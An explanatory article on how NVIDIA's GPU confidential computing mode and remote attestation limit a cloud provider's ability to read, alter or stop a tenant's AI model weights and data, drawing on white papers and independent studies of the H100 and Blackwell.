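# GPU confidential computing and attestation as limits on cloud providers' access to AI workloads

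## What can a cloud provider see and do when it hosts someone else's AI model?

Confidential computing is a group of hardware features that keep the owner of a computer from reading or changing what a customer runs on it. Intel and AMD built such features into their server processors, and NVIDIA added its own to data-center GPUs with the H100, releasing an early version of the software in July 2023. AI companies are interested because many train and run their models on machines that belong to someone else, usually a cloud provider such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google. Such a company most wants to protect its model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who copies them has the model. The largest models have between hundreds of billions and a few trillion weights, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the security firm Pattern Labs and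 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.

*Hardware VM Isolation in the Cloud*, an article on AMD's version of confidential computing, opens by comparing cloud customers to apartment renters, who expect the landlord to stay out. Cloud companies arguably do their best to keep customers' data separate, but the hardware in an ordinary server does little to enforce this.

### An ordinary GPU server

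The DGX H100, whose parts list NVIDIA publishes, is a typical machine. Two general-purpose processors (CPUs) run the operating system and direct the work, using 2 terabytes of main memory on 32 plug-in modules. Eight GPUs do the arithmetic. Each GPU has 80 gigabytes of its own fast memory (640 across all eight) in the same package as the chip. While a model runs, this memory holds the part that the GPU works on. Data and commands pass between the CPUs and the GPUs over PCIe, the standard connection for expansion cards. The GPUs also exchange data with each other over NVLink, NVIDIA's own link, at 900 gigabytes a second.

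Newer servers mostly use a larger version of this design. The DGX B300 has eight GPUs with 288 gigabytes of memory each, according to NVIDIA's user guide (2025). Some designs differ, such as the rack-scale GB300, where a tray holds four GPUs and two NVIDIA CPUs, and a form of NVLink replaces PCIe between the CPUs and GPUs (NVIDIA, *Appendix B*).

The motherboard also has a small separate computer, the baseboard management controller (BMC), with its own network port. It works even when too few power supplies are running for the server to boot. According to Nertney's *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (2023), a technician who logs into the BMC can use a virtual screen and keyboard for the whole machine, turn the power on and off, update firmware, and inspect the GPUs.

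Cloud customers usually rent a virtual machine (VM), a simulated computer that shares a physical one with others. The provider's hypervisor creates the VMs and allocates memory, processor time and GPUs to each. The hypervisor, the host operating system and the provider's administration tools together make up the host. The *Technology brief* from Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) lists four layers under a customer's application: the guest operating system inside the VM, the hypervisor, the host operating system and the hardware. The application is only as safe as the weakest of them. A customer who rents the whole machine without a VM depends on fewer layers, but the provider still owns the hardware and its management controller.

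VMs are designed to keep customers out of each other's machines and out of the host, but they don't stop the host from accessing a customer's data. On an ordinary machine, the hypervisor assigns a VM its memory and can read all of it.

### From storage to the GPU

Loading a model mostly means copying files. NVIDIA's *Fast Model Weight Loading* reports load times for Kimi-K2.7-Code, a trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on two servers with eight H100s each. The weights took up 554 gibibytes (about 595 gigabytes) on an Azure file system. The first load took 76 minutes. After the engineers spread the files across more storage volumes and switched to a faster loading program, it took a little over 5 minutes, and each of the 16 GPUs held about 37 gibibytes. Anyone can download Kimi's weights, but a secret model on an ordinary machine is loaded the same way.

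The model's weight files begin in the provider's storage service. The server fetches them over the data-center network, often to a local drive first. NVIDIA describes this extra step for cloud storage such as Amazon's S3, and Microsoft (2026) describes it for the default loader on Azure. Software on the CPU then reads the files into main memory, and the GPUs copy the weights over PCIe into their own memory, where the weights stay while the model answers requests.

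Security engineers describe data as "at rest" when it is on a disk, "in transit" when it is crossing a network, and "in use" when it is in the memory of a machine computing with it.

Encryption protects stored data from a thief who steals a disk, but it may not protect it from the cloud provider, because the most convenient place for a tenant to keep the key is a key-management service in the same cloud. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an attacker who takes over the tenant's cloud administrator account, finds the encrypted weights and their key, edits one access policy and decrypts the weights. They count a compromise of the provider itself as the same risk. A tenant can avoid this by encrypting the files before uploading them and keeping the key elsewhere.

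TLS, the protocol that secures web pages, usually protects data in transit. It keeps anyone intercepting the traffic from reading it, but the program that receives and decrypts the data runs on the provider's machine.

Both measures therefore stop protecting the data when it has to be used. To answer a question, the GPU multiplies numbers derived from the user's text by the weights, and it needs those numbers unencrypted. There are methods for computing on encrypted data, such as homomorphic encryption, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judge them too immature for AI models at the necessary scale and speed, and the security writer Bruce Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, calls them expensive and esoteric. The server therefore has to decrypt the weights, and an ordinary server does this in main memory at the latest.

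From then on, the provider can access the workload in several ways. The hypervisor can copy the VM's memory. It can also reach the GPU's memory, because the host controls the PCIe connection. Someone with physical access to the machine can attach a PCIe analyzer, which Nertney describes as common in hardware testing, and record the traffic between CPU and GPU. The model's size is not much of an obstacle, since just one of the DGX H100's eight 3.84-terabyte data drives has room for six copies of Kimi.

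### Reading, altering and stopping

A host can do more than copy a model's weights. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, warns in *Confidential computing* that unauthorised people may access and modify data while a cloud service processes it unencrypted. A provider can also switch the machine off. Computer security conventionally treats access, modification and shutdown as threats to confidentiality, integrity and availability, respectively.

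| The provider's power | What the tenant loses | On an ordinary GPU server |
|---|---|---|
| To read | Confidentiality | Copy the weights out of memory; read users' prompts and the model's answers |
| To alter | Integrity | Change weights or code in memory; run a cheaper model in place of the tenant's; edit answers on the way out |
| To stop | Availability | Cut the power or the network; delete the VM or refuse to start it; cap the power so that it runs slowly |

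It helps to consider the provider's powers to copy, alter and shut down a model separately, because a defence against one can leave another intact. Copying leaves the original in place, so a tenant may never find out. Alterations may show in the model's answers, though a small change could pass for ordinary error. A tenant notices a shutdown at once but can do nothing about it from inside the machine.

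A cloud provider that cannot read an encrypted message can still corrupt it, and Nertney warns that the resulting errors may go unnoticed. *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2023), published by the Confidential Computing Consortium, the industry body that sets the field's terms, defines confidentiality as stopping unauthorized viewing and integrity as preventing or detecting unauthorized changes. Detection is weaker than prevention because the provider can still make a computation fail by tampering with a message so that the GPU rejects it.

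Someone other than the company itself could misuse these powers. Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume an attacker who controls everything outside the protected area, and they mention a cyberattack and an insider as two ways this could happen. An intruder who has taken over the host can do whatever the host can do. A well-intentioned provider might therefore want to give up some of its own access. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list this among the provider's aims, since it can then assure customers that it cannot see their data.

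### Tenants, providers and the people behind them

The tenant is the customer who runs a model or processes data on the provider's machines. The chipmaker designs the processors and signs their firmware and identity keys. For GPU servers, the chipmakers are NVIDIA and a CPU maker, usually Intel or AMD. The tenant may also have end users, who type questions into its product and may not know whose hardware produces the reply. Schneier describes confidential computing as a separation of roles in which one company runs the chip, another secures it, and the customer controls the data. On an ordinary server, the provider that runs the chip can also access the data.

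A lab exposes the most when it trains a model on rented machines. The weights are created on the provider's hardware, alongside the training data and code, and the lab saves intermediate copies to storage during training. Most published designs, including the one by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, start with a finished model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic do note that the owner of a model with dangerous capabilities may want its weights sealed from the start of training, so that even the owner cannot access them directly.

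When a lab serves users from rented machines, the provider hosts the model's trained weights and handles users' text. The lab may build the service itself on rented VMs and GPUs, or the provider may run it, as Amazon does with Bedrock and Google with Vertex AI. In simpler designs, the user's encrypted connection ends at the provider's front-end servers, which decrypt the prompt and pass it to the model. This protects the prompt in transit but gives the provider access to the text. Alternatively, the user's device can encrypt the prompt so that only the protected program running the model can decrypt it.

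A lab can also place its model on a customer's own hardware, which a hospital that cannot send patient records elsewhere might want. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* notes that companies with such requirements often have to build their own models or use open-source ones, because model developers want cryptographic guarantees before they let proprietary weights leave their control. The customer owns the infrastructure in this arrangement, so it has the access a cloud provider would otherwise have. This is arguably the hardest case for the lab, because the customer keeps the server in its own building, where its own technicians can work on it for as long as it likes.

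Providers also have reason to distrust tenants. NVIDIA points out that an infrastructure owner cannot know that a tenant's workload is harmless, and that the workload may contain code meant to break out into the host. The provider still needs protection against the tenant even when it cannot see the tenant's work.

### What confidential computing promises

Confidential computing is built on the trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor that hardware isolates from all other software on the machine, including the hypervisor and operating system. Programs inside the TEE work on decrypted data as usual, and no program outside it can read that data, whatever its privileges.

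A confidential virtual machine (CVM) is an entire VM running inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). The processor encrypts the VM's memory so that the host cannot read it. The Linux kernel documentation's *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization* classifies CVMs as a subclass of confidential computing. Tenants can move existing software into a CVM without rewriting it. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026) describes this move as the entry level, which meets the definition of confidential computing only with remote attestation, a signed proof of what hardware and software a machine is running. A CVM on the CPU does not by itself protect the GPU, so NVIDIA had to build its own protections.

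Attestation relies on older tools, including the hash, a short fingerprint of fixed length that a program computes from data of any size. Changing even one bit of the data changes the hash, and nobody has a practical way to make different data with the same hash. When NVIDIA's engineers rearranged the Kimi files on disk, they confirmed that every bit had survived by recomputing each file's hash with a standard function called SHA-256. A tenant can run the same check on a rented machine, but the host can alter the system that returns the result, so a provider able to tamper with the weights could tamper with the check too.

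A digital signature shows who vouches for a piece of data. The signer computes it with a secret private key, and anyone can verify it with the matching public key. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular company or device. Certificates form chains, each signed with the key that the next one certifies, up to a root that the checker has decided to trust. Ordinary servers already use certificates at start-up. According to Nertney, the motherboard holds certificates from operating-system makers such as Microsoft and Red Hat, and the machine halts if the first program it loads lacks a matching signature. The server's owner does that check, whereas in confidential computing the tenant checks the owner's machine, and the root of the chain belongs to the chipmaker.

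How well these protections limit a cloud provider depends on their threat model, which sets out the attackers and attacks they claim to withstand and those they exclude. According to Nertney, NVIDIA's threat model for the H100 covers software attacks and "basic" physical attacks, such as recording PCIe traffic. It excludes sophisticated physical attacks and denial of service, which means stopping a machine or blocking access to it. NVIDIA therefore claims to prevent a provider from reading or altering a workload, except through sophisticated physical attacks, but does not claim to prevent the provider from stopping it.

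Opinions differ on whether that level of effort is high enough. *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, values confidential computing as an additional layer of defence that may make attacks from the host more complex, but it also points to vulnerabilities and a lack of security certifications. Schneier objects to the exclusion of physical attacks, which he thinks are exactly what these enclaves should withstand. His objection is especially strong here because whoever owns the machines has physical access to them. The RAND research report *Securing AI Model Weights*, on which Pattern Labs and Anthropic draw, requires protection against physical attack for models that must withstand theft by state-sponsored groups or by the most capable states.

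How far confidential computing limits a provider depends on which of the three powers it takes away, and how much effort the provider puts into getting around it. An administrator typing commands at a console is much easier to keep out than a technician who can open the server and attach a recording device. A well-funded organisation that owns the building and can spend months on a single chip is harder still to keep out.

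## How does NVIDIA's confidential computing mode keep the host out of the GPU?

A CVM does not protect the GPU, so NVIDIA built a confidential computing mode (CC mode) into the H100, its Hopper-generation data-center GPU. In CC mode, a tenant's data is encrypted whenever it enters or leaves the GPU, and a hardware firewall blocks the host from accessing the GPU's working memory and most of its controls.

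NVIDIA describes CC mode in white papers but publishes no full specification. Much of what outsiders know about its inner workings comes from *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025, presented at MLSys 2026), by Gu, Valdez and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University. They used a machine with two 84-core AMD processors and eight H100s. CC mode on this machine could protect only one GPU at a time, so they assigned a single H100 to a CVM. They tried two CVMs, each with 64 gigabytes of memory and a different version of NVIDIA's GPU driver.

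NVIDIA publishes the source code of some parts of the driver, and the researchers added code to log each exchange with the GPU. For the closed parts, they recorded the calls that NVIDIA's software made to OpenSSL, an encryption library. They then compared what they saw with NVIDIA's patents.

### Starting a protected GPU

CC mode requires a CVM, which runs on a CPU with Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP. The CPU encrypts each CVM's memory with a different temporary key. The hypervisor still creates the CVM and assigns the GPU to it, but the driver runs inside the CVM, so the host cannot reach the driver's encryption keys. Gu and colleagues point out that, as a result, anyone who breaks into the CVM has also broken the GPU's protection.

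Several small processors manage the GPU, separate from the cores that do the arithmetic. One of them, the foundation security processor, starts early and runs only code that NVIDIA has signed. The driver then supplies firmware for another, the system processor, which manages the GPU's memory and other resources. This firmware first sits in ordinary shared memory, where the host could change it, so the foundation security processor copies the first part into the GPU and checks NVIDIA's signature before letting it run. That part then copies and checks the rest. A provider therefore cannot run its own firmware on these processors without forging NVIDIA's signature or stealing its signing key.

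Next, the driver and the system processor agree on a secret using SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), an industry standard for identifying devices and setting up encrypted connections between them. Nertney describes the method as a Diffie-Hellman exchange. Each side chooses a private number and sends the other a value computed from it. Each then combines the value it received with its own private number, and both arrive at the same master secret. The host can copy every message but has no practical way to compute the secret from them.

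A host could try to impersonate the GPU during this exchange, so the tenant must also use remote attestation to check that it is communicating with the real GPU. According to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), programs written for CUDA, NVIDIA's system for computing on its GPUs, can run only after attestation succeeds.

The driver and GPU derive separate keys from the master secret for different parts of the GPU, instead of encrypting messages with the master secret itself. Gu and colleagues list 44 of these keys on the H100.

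| Part of the GPU | Its work in CC mode | What its keys protect | Keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| System processor | Runs the management firmware | Commands and replies (2), small memory transfers (2), reports of memory errors (2) | 6 |
| Secure processor | Checks signed commands, decrypts data, wipes memory | Data and signatures from user programs (2), from the driver (2), and for memory wiping (2) | 6 |
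| Eight copy engines | Move data in and out of the GPU | For each engine, traffic to and from the GPU, with separate keys for user programs and the driver (4 per engine) | 32 |

Because the keys are separate, a program that holds the user keys cannot forge the driver's messages, and someone who learned the key for traffic into the GPU could not decrypt the traffic coming out.

### From the CVM's memory to the GPU

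A GPU normally fetches data by direct memory access (DMA), reading main memory without involving the CPU's cores. It cannot read a CVM's private memory this way because the CPU blocks outside devices from accessing it. The CVM instead shares a small staging buffer, which NVIDIA calls a bounce buffer, with the rest of the machine. The host can read everything in this buffer, so the CVM must encrypt data before putting it there.

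A block of model weights would travel like this:

1. A program in the CVM decrypts part of the weight file. The block is now readable to that program, but the CPU encrypts it again, with the CVM's own memory key, whenever it goes out to the memory modules.
2. NVIDIA's software in the CVM encrypts the block with the key for one copy engine and adds an authentication tag, a short code that depends on both the key and the encrypted data.
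3. The software places the encrypted block and its tag in the staging buffer.
4. The copy engine fetches them over PCIe. Someone recording the link with a PCIe analyzer sees only the encrypted version.
5. The copy engine recomputes the tag, and if it matches, decrypts the block and writes it to the protected region, the part of GPU memory that the firewall closes to the host.

The model's answers go back the same way, encrypted by the GPU and decrypted in the CVM.

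The encryption method, 256-bit AES-GCM, prevents the host from reading the data and also detects tampering. If the host changes one bit of the block in the staging buffer, the tags no longer match and the transfer fails with an error. Each side also keeps a counter that advances with every message and feeds into the encryption. If the host saves an old block with its valid tag and sends it again later, the block no longer fits the receiver's counter and the tag check fails. Nertney and Mandakolathur add that reusing a counter value under the same key would weaken the encryption, so NVIDIA's software replaces the key before the counter runs out.

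Gu and colleagues could not observe all of these steps because CUDA, which handles the transfer of weights and user data, is closed-source. They saw CUDA request the copy engines' keys and pass them to OpenSSL, and inferred the rest, partly from how the open drivers work.

A later test fits their account. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, used an Intel server with eight B200s, from the generation after Hopper. While copying 8.25 gibibytes from a GPU to the CVM, they counted 17,505 calls to OpenSSL's decryption function, which together covered 8.44 gibibytes, so nearly all the data, if not all of it, arrived encrypted. Each call handled about 517 kilobytes, the size of the staging buffer. If loading used pieces of the same size, each GPU's 37 gibibytes of Kimi's weights in NVIDIA's loading test would need about 77,000 of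 them.

### Unencrypted inside the GPU

The encryption ends inside the GPU. Its cores compute on unencrypted numbers, and its memory holds the weights, the user's text and all intermediate results unencrypted, whereas a CVM's data in main memory is encrypted.

Nertney justifies this by pointing out that a GPU's memory chips share a package with the processor, so nobody can fit an ordinary recording device between them, as they could with a plug-in memory module. Reading the data would mean opening the package and probing the connections inside. Gu and colleagues expect such an attack to be difficult and quite likely to destroy the chip. NVIDIA excludes it from the threat model.

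Access rules protect the weights inside the GPU. The idea came from film playback, where NVIDIA's GPUs already used a protected region of memory to stop people from copying decoded video. In confidential computing mode, the PCIe firewall blocks the host from the protected region. Other rules stop data from leaving by accident or through a malicious program. Once one of the GPU's computing units has read from the protected region, the hardware blocks it from any memory outside that region, and trying to write there causes an error. A copy engine can move data out, but it encrypts the data on the way.

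Anyone who ran their own code on the GPU's management processors might be able to bypass these rules, so the signature check at start-up and the quality of the firmware NVIDIA signs matter as much as the encryption.

### Protecting the commands

A host that cannot read the weights might still try to send the GPU its own commands, such as one that copies the protected region to unprotected memory. On an ordinary machine, the driver writes its commands to memory that the GPU and the host can also reach, then signals the GPU to fetch them.

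Gu and colleagues traced how CC mode changes this for the part of the driver that moves data between main memory and GPU memory. The driver first sends the secure processor setup commands, which it signs but doesn't encrypt because they are the same each time and contain no secrets. The secure processor checks the signatures and sets up 16 channels, whose command queues are inside the protected region.

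From then on, the driver encrypts each job and leaves it in a staging buffer. A fixed command already inside the GPU decrypts the job into the protected region, and a copy engine runs it there. The driver receives an encrypted signal when the job is finished. A second, paired channel resets the first for the next job.

The GPU also reports memory errors, such as a program trying to read an address that doesn't exist. The driver normally reads these reports directly from a buffer on the GPU. In CC mode that buffer lies in the protected region, so the system processor encrypts each report and places it in a staging buffer for the driver to collect.

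Gu and colleagues conclude in their conference slides that CC mode "secures bulk data, but not always the context around it", because some bookkeeping, such as the positions of commands in a queue, stays visible to the host and open to tampering.

### What the host can still see

A computer controls a GPU partly through registers, small storage locations on the chip that hold settings and status information. The host can read and write them through a window in its own address space. On an ordinary machine, an administrator can use such windows to change settings or read the GPU's memory. CC mode filters access through the register window, using a mechanism NVIDIA calls the BAR0 decoupler.

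To measure how much the filter hides, Gu and colleagues wrote a program that read the whole window, as an attacker on the host might. It read the H100's 16-megabyte window four bytes at a time, in about 4.2 million reads. With CC mode off, 7.94% of these four-byte fields returned a nonzero value and 80.25% returned an error. With CC mode on, 99.78% returned zero, 0.19% returned an error, and 1,042 fields (0.02%) still returned nonzero values.

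The filter clearly works, since the number of readable values fell from roughly 333,000 to 1,042. It is harder to say what the remaining values represent, because NVIDIA doesn't document most of its registers. Gu and colleagues ask the company to explain what the exposed registers do and why the host needs them. Some must serve ordinary management. Asad and Grunseid, for example, set the GPU's mode through this same window. The scan covered only reads, so it does not show which registers a host can still write to.

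According to Nertney, CC mode also restricts other ways a provider could inspect a GPU. It limits the server's management controller to reading the card's general health, and switches off JTAG, a connection that engineers use to debug chips. It also disables the performance counters, which record how hard different parts of the GPU are working and could reveal something about the program running on it. Developers need those counters to make their software faster, so NVIDIA offers a variant, CC-DevTools, that keeps the encryption but leaves the counters on. A tenant with real secrets should check that the GPU is not in this variant.

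### The parts that outsiders cannot inspect

Gu and colleagues could study the messages to and from the GPU's small processors, but not the firmware running on them. NVIDIA publishes that firmware only as machine code, and some of it never leaves the chip. They therefore worked out each processor's role from its messages and from NVIDIA's patents, which the company's lawyers wrote in deliberately broad terms.

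Some basic facts about the design remain uncertain. In a 2023 talk, NVIDIA engineers said that the foundation security processor switches on CC mode and produces the attestation report, but in the patents the secure processor does both. Gu and colleagues think NVIDIA moved these tasks from one processor to the other as the design developed. They add that this makes no difference to security, because the tenant has to trust both processors anyway. They also could not determine how the system processor starts the secure processor, or why the secure processor can decrypt data but not encrypt it.

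The largest gap is in CUDA. The researchers graded six routes that data takes between the CVM and the GPU, and marked CUDA's as unknown for both confidentiality and integrity. That route carries the weights, the users' data and the programs that run the model, which are what a tenant most wants to protect. The researchers describe how CUDA should protect each of these, but call their account "reasoned speculation".

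Both teams recorded encryption calls, which suggest that CUDA's protection works at least for large transfers, and nothing here indicates that it is weak. But a tenant who wants more assurance than that has to rely on NVIDIA's statements.

### What a reset does

The hypervisor turns a GPU's CC mode on or off, either by a command over PCIe or through the management controller. The GPU stores this setting in a small permanent memory on the card and applies it only after a reset, which restarts the GPU but not the server.

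According to Nertney, during the reset the GPU locks its memory against reads, wipes the memory and registers, and then sets up the firewall for the new mode. Changing modes requires this reset, so a provider that switches CC mode off after a tenant has loaded a model gets a GPU with empty memory and cannot read the weights through the reopened window. The memory lock is also meant to prevent cold-boot attacks, in which someone restarts a machine and reads what is left in its memory.

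A reset or shutting down the CVM also destroys the session keys, so anyone who has recorded the encrypted PCIe traffic can no longer steal the keys to decrypt it. Nertney and Mandakolathur present this as a safeguard against a hypervisor that cuts off the power. The provider can end the tenant's work at any time, but it should not learn anything by doing so.

NVIDIA's driver normally shuts down when no program is using the GPU, and in CC mode that would destroy the keys. The GPU will not establish new ones until it is reset again, so NVIDIA tells tenants to run a small background program that keeps the driver loaded.

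The driver also wipes memory while the GPU is running, whenever a program frees some of it. Gu and colleagues observed this. The driver splits a large area into chunks and signs a wipe command for each, and the secure processor checks the signature before filling the chunk with zeros. For the wipe at reset, they relied on NVIDIA's patents and reported no test. This difference in evidence matters to a tenant whose provider later assigns the same GPU to someone else.

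### From one GPU to a whole rack

The largest models need several GPUs working together. Protecting a group is harder than protecting one GPU because the NVLink traffic between GPUs doesn't pass through the CPU.

In the 2023 white paper, Nertney wrote that H100s in CC mode would encrypt the data they send each other. The first software releases allowed only one GPU per CVM. NVIDIA later added a mode called Protected PCIe, which assigns all eight GPUs of a server to a single CVM. It encrypts traffic between the CPU and the GPUs, but Nertney and Mandakolathur state that data on NVLink stays unencrypted. Gu and colleagues attribute this to concerns about speed, citing an NVIDIA presentation. All eight GPUs belong to one tenant, so no other customer's GPU is on the link. However, someone who can intercept traffic at the links, or at the switch chips that connect them, might read or alter it.

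The next generation, Blackwell, closes this gap. In 2026, NVIDIA listed the B200 and B300 servers as supporting CC mode on up to eight GPUs with encrypted NVLink. Asad and Grunseid ran models across eight B200s in this mode and measured a slowdown in the traffic between GPUs, which they attribute to the encryption. They say they did not audit any security property, so their results show that the mode works on real servers but not whether it would withstand an attacker.

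NVIDIA also plans to eliminate the staging buffer. On Blackwell, the GPU and CPU could encrypt the PCIe link itself in hardware, and the CVM could then let the GPU access its private memory after checking the GPU's identity. This would remove a step from every transfer. It would also improve security, because developers now have to decide how to protect each kind of data in the shared buffer, and Gu and colleagues warn that they may miss some. The CPU, GPU, firmware and driver must all support the new method. According to the release notes that Gu and colleagues consulted, NVIDIA's driver version 590 offered only staging buffers on both Hopper and Blackwell. Asad and Grunseid found them still in use on the B200 in June 2026, with version 595.

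Not every Blackwell machine can offer the full protection. The rack-scale GB300 uses NVIDIA's own Grace CPU, and NVIDIA's comparison of its processors lists confidential computing as not available on Grace. Without a CVM on the CPU, the host could access the driver and its keys.

NVIDIA's newer Vera CPU supports confidential computing. Vera CPUs and Rubin GPUs make up the Vera Rubin NVL72, a 72-GPU rack that NVIDIA calls the first rack-scale trusted execution environment. If the protection works as claimed, a tenant could spread a model across the whole rack without exposing it on the links between chips.

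| Generation | Largest protected group | Traffic between GPUs | Outside tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100) | One GPU, or all eight in a server with Protected PCIe | Unencrypted | Gu and colleagues studied the design, on one GPU |
| Blackwell (B200, B300) | Up to eight GPUs | Encrypted | Asad and Grunseid measured speed, on eight B200s |
| Vera Rubin (NVL72) | A whole rack, according to NVIDIA | Inside the protected rack, according to NVIDIA | Neither team tested it |

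There is less independent evidence for larger groups of protected GPUs. Across the three generations, the only detailed security study of the design covers a single H100. A company with a very large model would need the larger groups, which outsiders have examined least.

### Earlier designs and AMD

Academic researchers proposed confidential GPUs several years before NVIDIA sold one, beginning with Graviton (2018). Graviton called for changes to the part of the GPU that processes commands, and its designers could test it only in emulation. HIX (2019) instead changed the connection between CPU and GPU, but it did not protect against physical attacks on PCIe or the GPU's memory.

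AMD, NVIDIA's main competitor in data-center GPUs, has confidential computing in its CPUs, but there is little sign that its GPUs have an equivalent to CC mode. *SoK*, a survey by Wang, Huang and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, reviewed 51 designs for protecting GPUs and other accelerators. The H100 is the only commercial GPU among them. AMD's entry in the survey is SEV-TIO, a CPU feature that lets a CVM give an outside device access to its private memory. SEV-TIO would work with a confidential GPU, but it does not make an ordinary GPU confidential.

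The list also includes Honeycomb, a 2023 academic design for AMD's GPUs. It needs no new GPU hardware, because its software checks each GPU program before it runs to make sure it will stay within its own memory. The survey's newest designs date from 2025, so it would not include anything AMD has released since.

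## What does remote attestation prove, and whom must the tenant still trust?

CC mode protects a tenant only if it is on, and the tenant cannot see that directly. The provider controls the machine and its network connection, so it could rent out an ordinary virtual machine that looks like a protected one. Remote attestation gives the tenant evidence that the provider cannot easily fake, because the processor signs it with a key the provider does not have.

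The verifier is the program or service that checks this evidence. It first sends the machine a challenge, a random number it has never used before. The machine returns a signed report containing the challenge and measurements, which are hashes of firmware, software and settings. The verifier checks the signature and follows the certificate chain from the signing key to the chipmaker's root. It then compares the measurements with reference values, the hashes a correct machine should produce, and issues a verdict.

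Each step prevents a different deception. Without the challenge, a provider could save a report from a correctly configured machine and reuse it after changing the settings. Without the certificate chain, it could sign a false report with its own key. Without reference values, the tenant could tell that the processor was genuine but not what it was running.

### The GPU's report

NVIDIA fuses a unique identity key into each GPU during manufacture. According to NVIDIA, this key never reaches software, firmware or the host. The GPU signs its reports with a second key, called the attestation key. Gu and colleagues, who intercepted reports and certificates on their H100, explain that the GPU derives this key by mixing its fused secret with measurements of its firmware. If the measured firmware changes, so does the attestation key.

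Five certificates connect the attestation key to NVIDIA:

| Certificate | What it certifies | Where the verifier gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | The key that signs this GPU's reports | The GPU |
| Device identity | The identity key fused into this GPU | The GPU |
| Provisioner | The NVIDIA key that signs device identity certificates | The driver |
| Model | The NVIDIA key that signs the provisioner certificate | The driver |
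| Root | NVIDIA's root key | The driver, but the verifier substitutes its own copy |

The verifier uses its own copy of the root certificate because a compromised driver could otherwise supply a complete false certificate chain, including the root. It also checks with NVIDIA's revocation service that each certificate is still valid. NVIDIA can therefore withdraw trust from a GPU or a piece of software, which could also stop a tenant's work.

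The attestation report contains 64 measurement records, each with a code for the type of measurement, a size and a hash. According to NVIDIA, the measurements include the hardware configuration, the firmware stored on the card (the VBIOS), the state of the GPU during start-up and operation, and the microcode that the driver loads onto the GPU. A separate block of data identifies the driver and VBIOS versions.

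The verifier uses those versions to download two reference files from NVIDIA, one for the driver and one for the VBIOS. NVIDIA generates these files when it builds the software, and signs them. The verifier checks the signatures, then checks that each measurement matches an allowed value. The GPU fails if any measurement doesn't match. If they all match, the tenant can switch the GPU to a "ready" state, in which it accepts work.

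A measurement mismatch can result from a repair rather than an attack. NVIDIA repairs some Hopper GPUs by permanently disabling faulty memory channels, which changes their measurements. NVIDIA warned that this could cause attestation failures with some version 550 drivers. A tenant that sees such a failure has to work out whether the card was repaired or compromised.

### NVIDIA's three services

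NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* describes separate services for reference files, certificate revocation and verification. The verification service compares a GPU's report with the reference files and returns a signed verdict. According to NVIDIA, this service runs inside its own attested enclave. NVIDIA collects the IP addresses and unique identities of the GPUs, so it can see which GPUs tenants are checking and from where. It promises to delete these records when it no longer needs them.

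A tenant can run the comparison on its own machine with NVIDIA's local verifier, but the verifier still fetches the reference files and certificate status from NVIDIA (Intel, 2026). A tenant that uses Intel's attestation service with NVIDIA's remote one gets no verdict when NVIDIA's service is unavailable.

A sample verdict in Intel's documentation covers two Blackwell GPUs. For each, it records that debugging is disabled, the GPU started securely, the challenge matches and the certificates are valid. It also includes one overall true-or-false result, which most automatic policies would act on.

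### The CPU's report

According to a reply on NVIDIA's developer forum, the "driver" measurements in NVIDIA's reference file cover the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, and NVIDIA's attestation does not check the kernel driver directly. The user who had asked the question, in a thread titled *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, had loaded a modified driver module and found that the GPU still passed.

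A tampered driver could give the GPU's encryption keys to the host even if the GPU passed every check. The tenant therefore also needs an attestation report from the CPU on the confidential virtual machine (CVM) that runs the driver.

*Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), a study by the security firm CENSUS of early-access H100 machines on Google Cloud, describes how Intel's version works. The CPU measures the CVM's initial contents, usually its start-up firmware. Four further registers accumulate hashes as the system boots and runs. The attestation report also contains a measurement of the TDX module, the Intel software that isolates CVMs from the host, and 64 bytes that software in the CVM can fill with any data.

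The CVM cannot sign this report in a form that outsiders can check, so it passes the report to a quoting enclave, a small protected program outside the VM. The enclave signs the report with a key that Intel has certified. The provider runs the quoting enclave, but Intel signs its code. AMD's processors have their own signed report.

The CPU's report covers the GPU driver only if the CVM measures the disk or files that contain the driver. CENSUS recommends Linux features for this, such as dm-verity, which checks a disk against a known hash whenever the system reads from it.

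The tenant also has to connect the two reports, or the provider could pair a good CVM with a bad GPU. In CENSUS's setup, the tenant's computer sent a challenge to the CVM, which created a new key pair and certificate for its web server. The CVM then put the challenge and a hash of the certificate into the 64 free bytes of the CPU report. The tenant's computer checked that report, then connected to the server holding that certificate. Software in the CVM then confirmed that the GPU was ready and in CC mode with its developer setting off, and obtained NVIDIA's verdict. The tenant could rely on the result because it had already verified that software.

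Intel now offers a combined check for a CVM and up to eight GPUs, which it calls the preferred method. The combined check did not yet work on Google Cloud in April 2025, when CENSUS published its study.

### Releasing a key to an attested machine

A tenant can encrypt the weights and have a key server release the key only to a machine that has passed attestation. This automatic check is safer than reading these reports and deciding manually whether to upload anything.

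Suppose that a lab wants to run a secret model on a provider's H100s. The example below follows the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, with a separate challenge and a GPU check added:

1. The lab builds the program that will load and run the model, packages it as a CVM image and calculates the image's measurement. It enters this value in the key server's policy, along with the oldest firmware versions that it will accept.
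2. The lab encrypts the weights with a random 256-bit data key. It then encrypts the data key with a second key that never leaves the key server, and uploads the encrypted weights and the encrypted data key to the provider's storage.
3. The provider starts the CVM and copies the encrypted files into it. So far, the program in the CVM can read no more of the model than the provider can.
4. The program opens an encrypted connection to the key server, which sends it a challenge. It creates a temporary key pair and requests a CPU report containing the challenge and a hash of the new public key. It also collects a report from the GPU.
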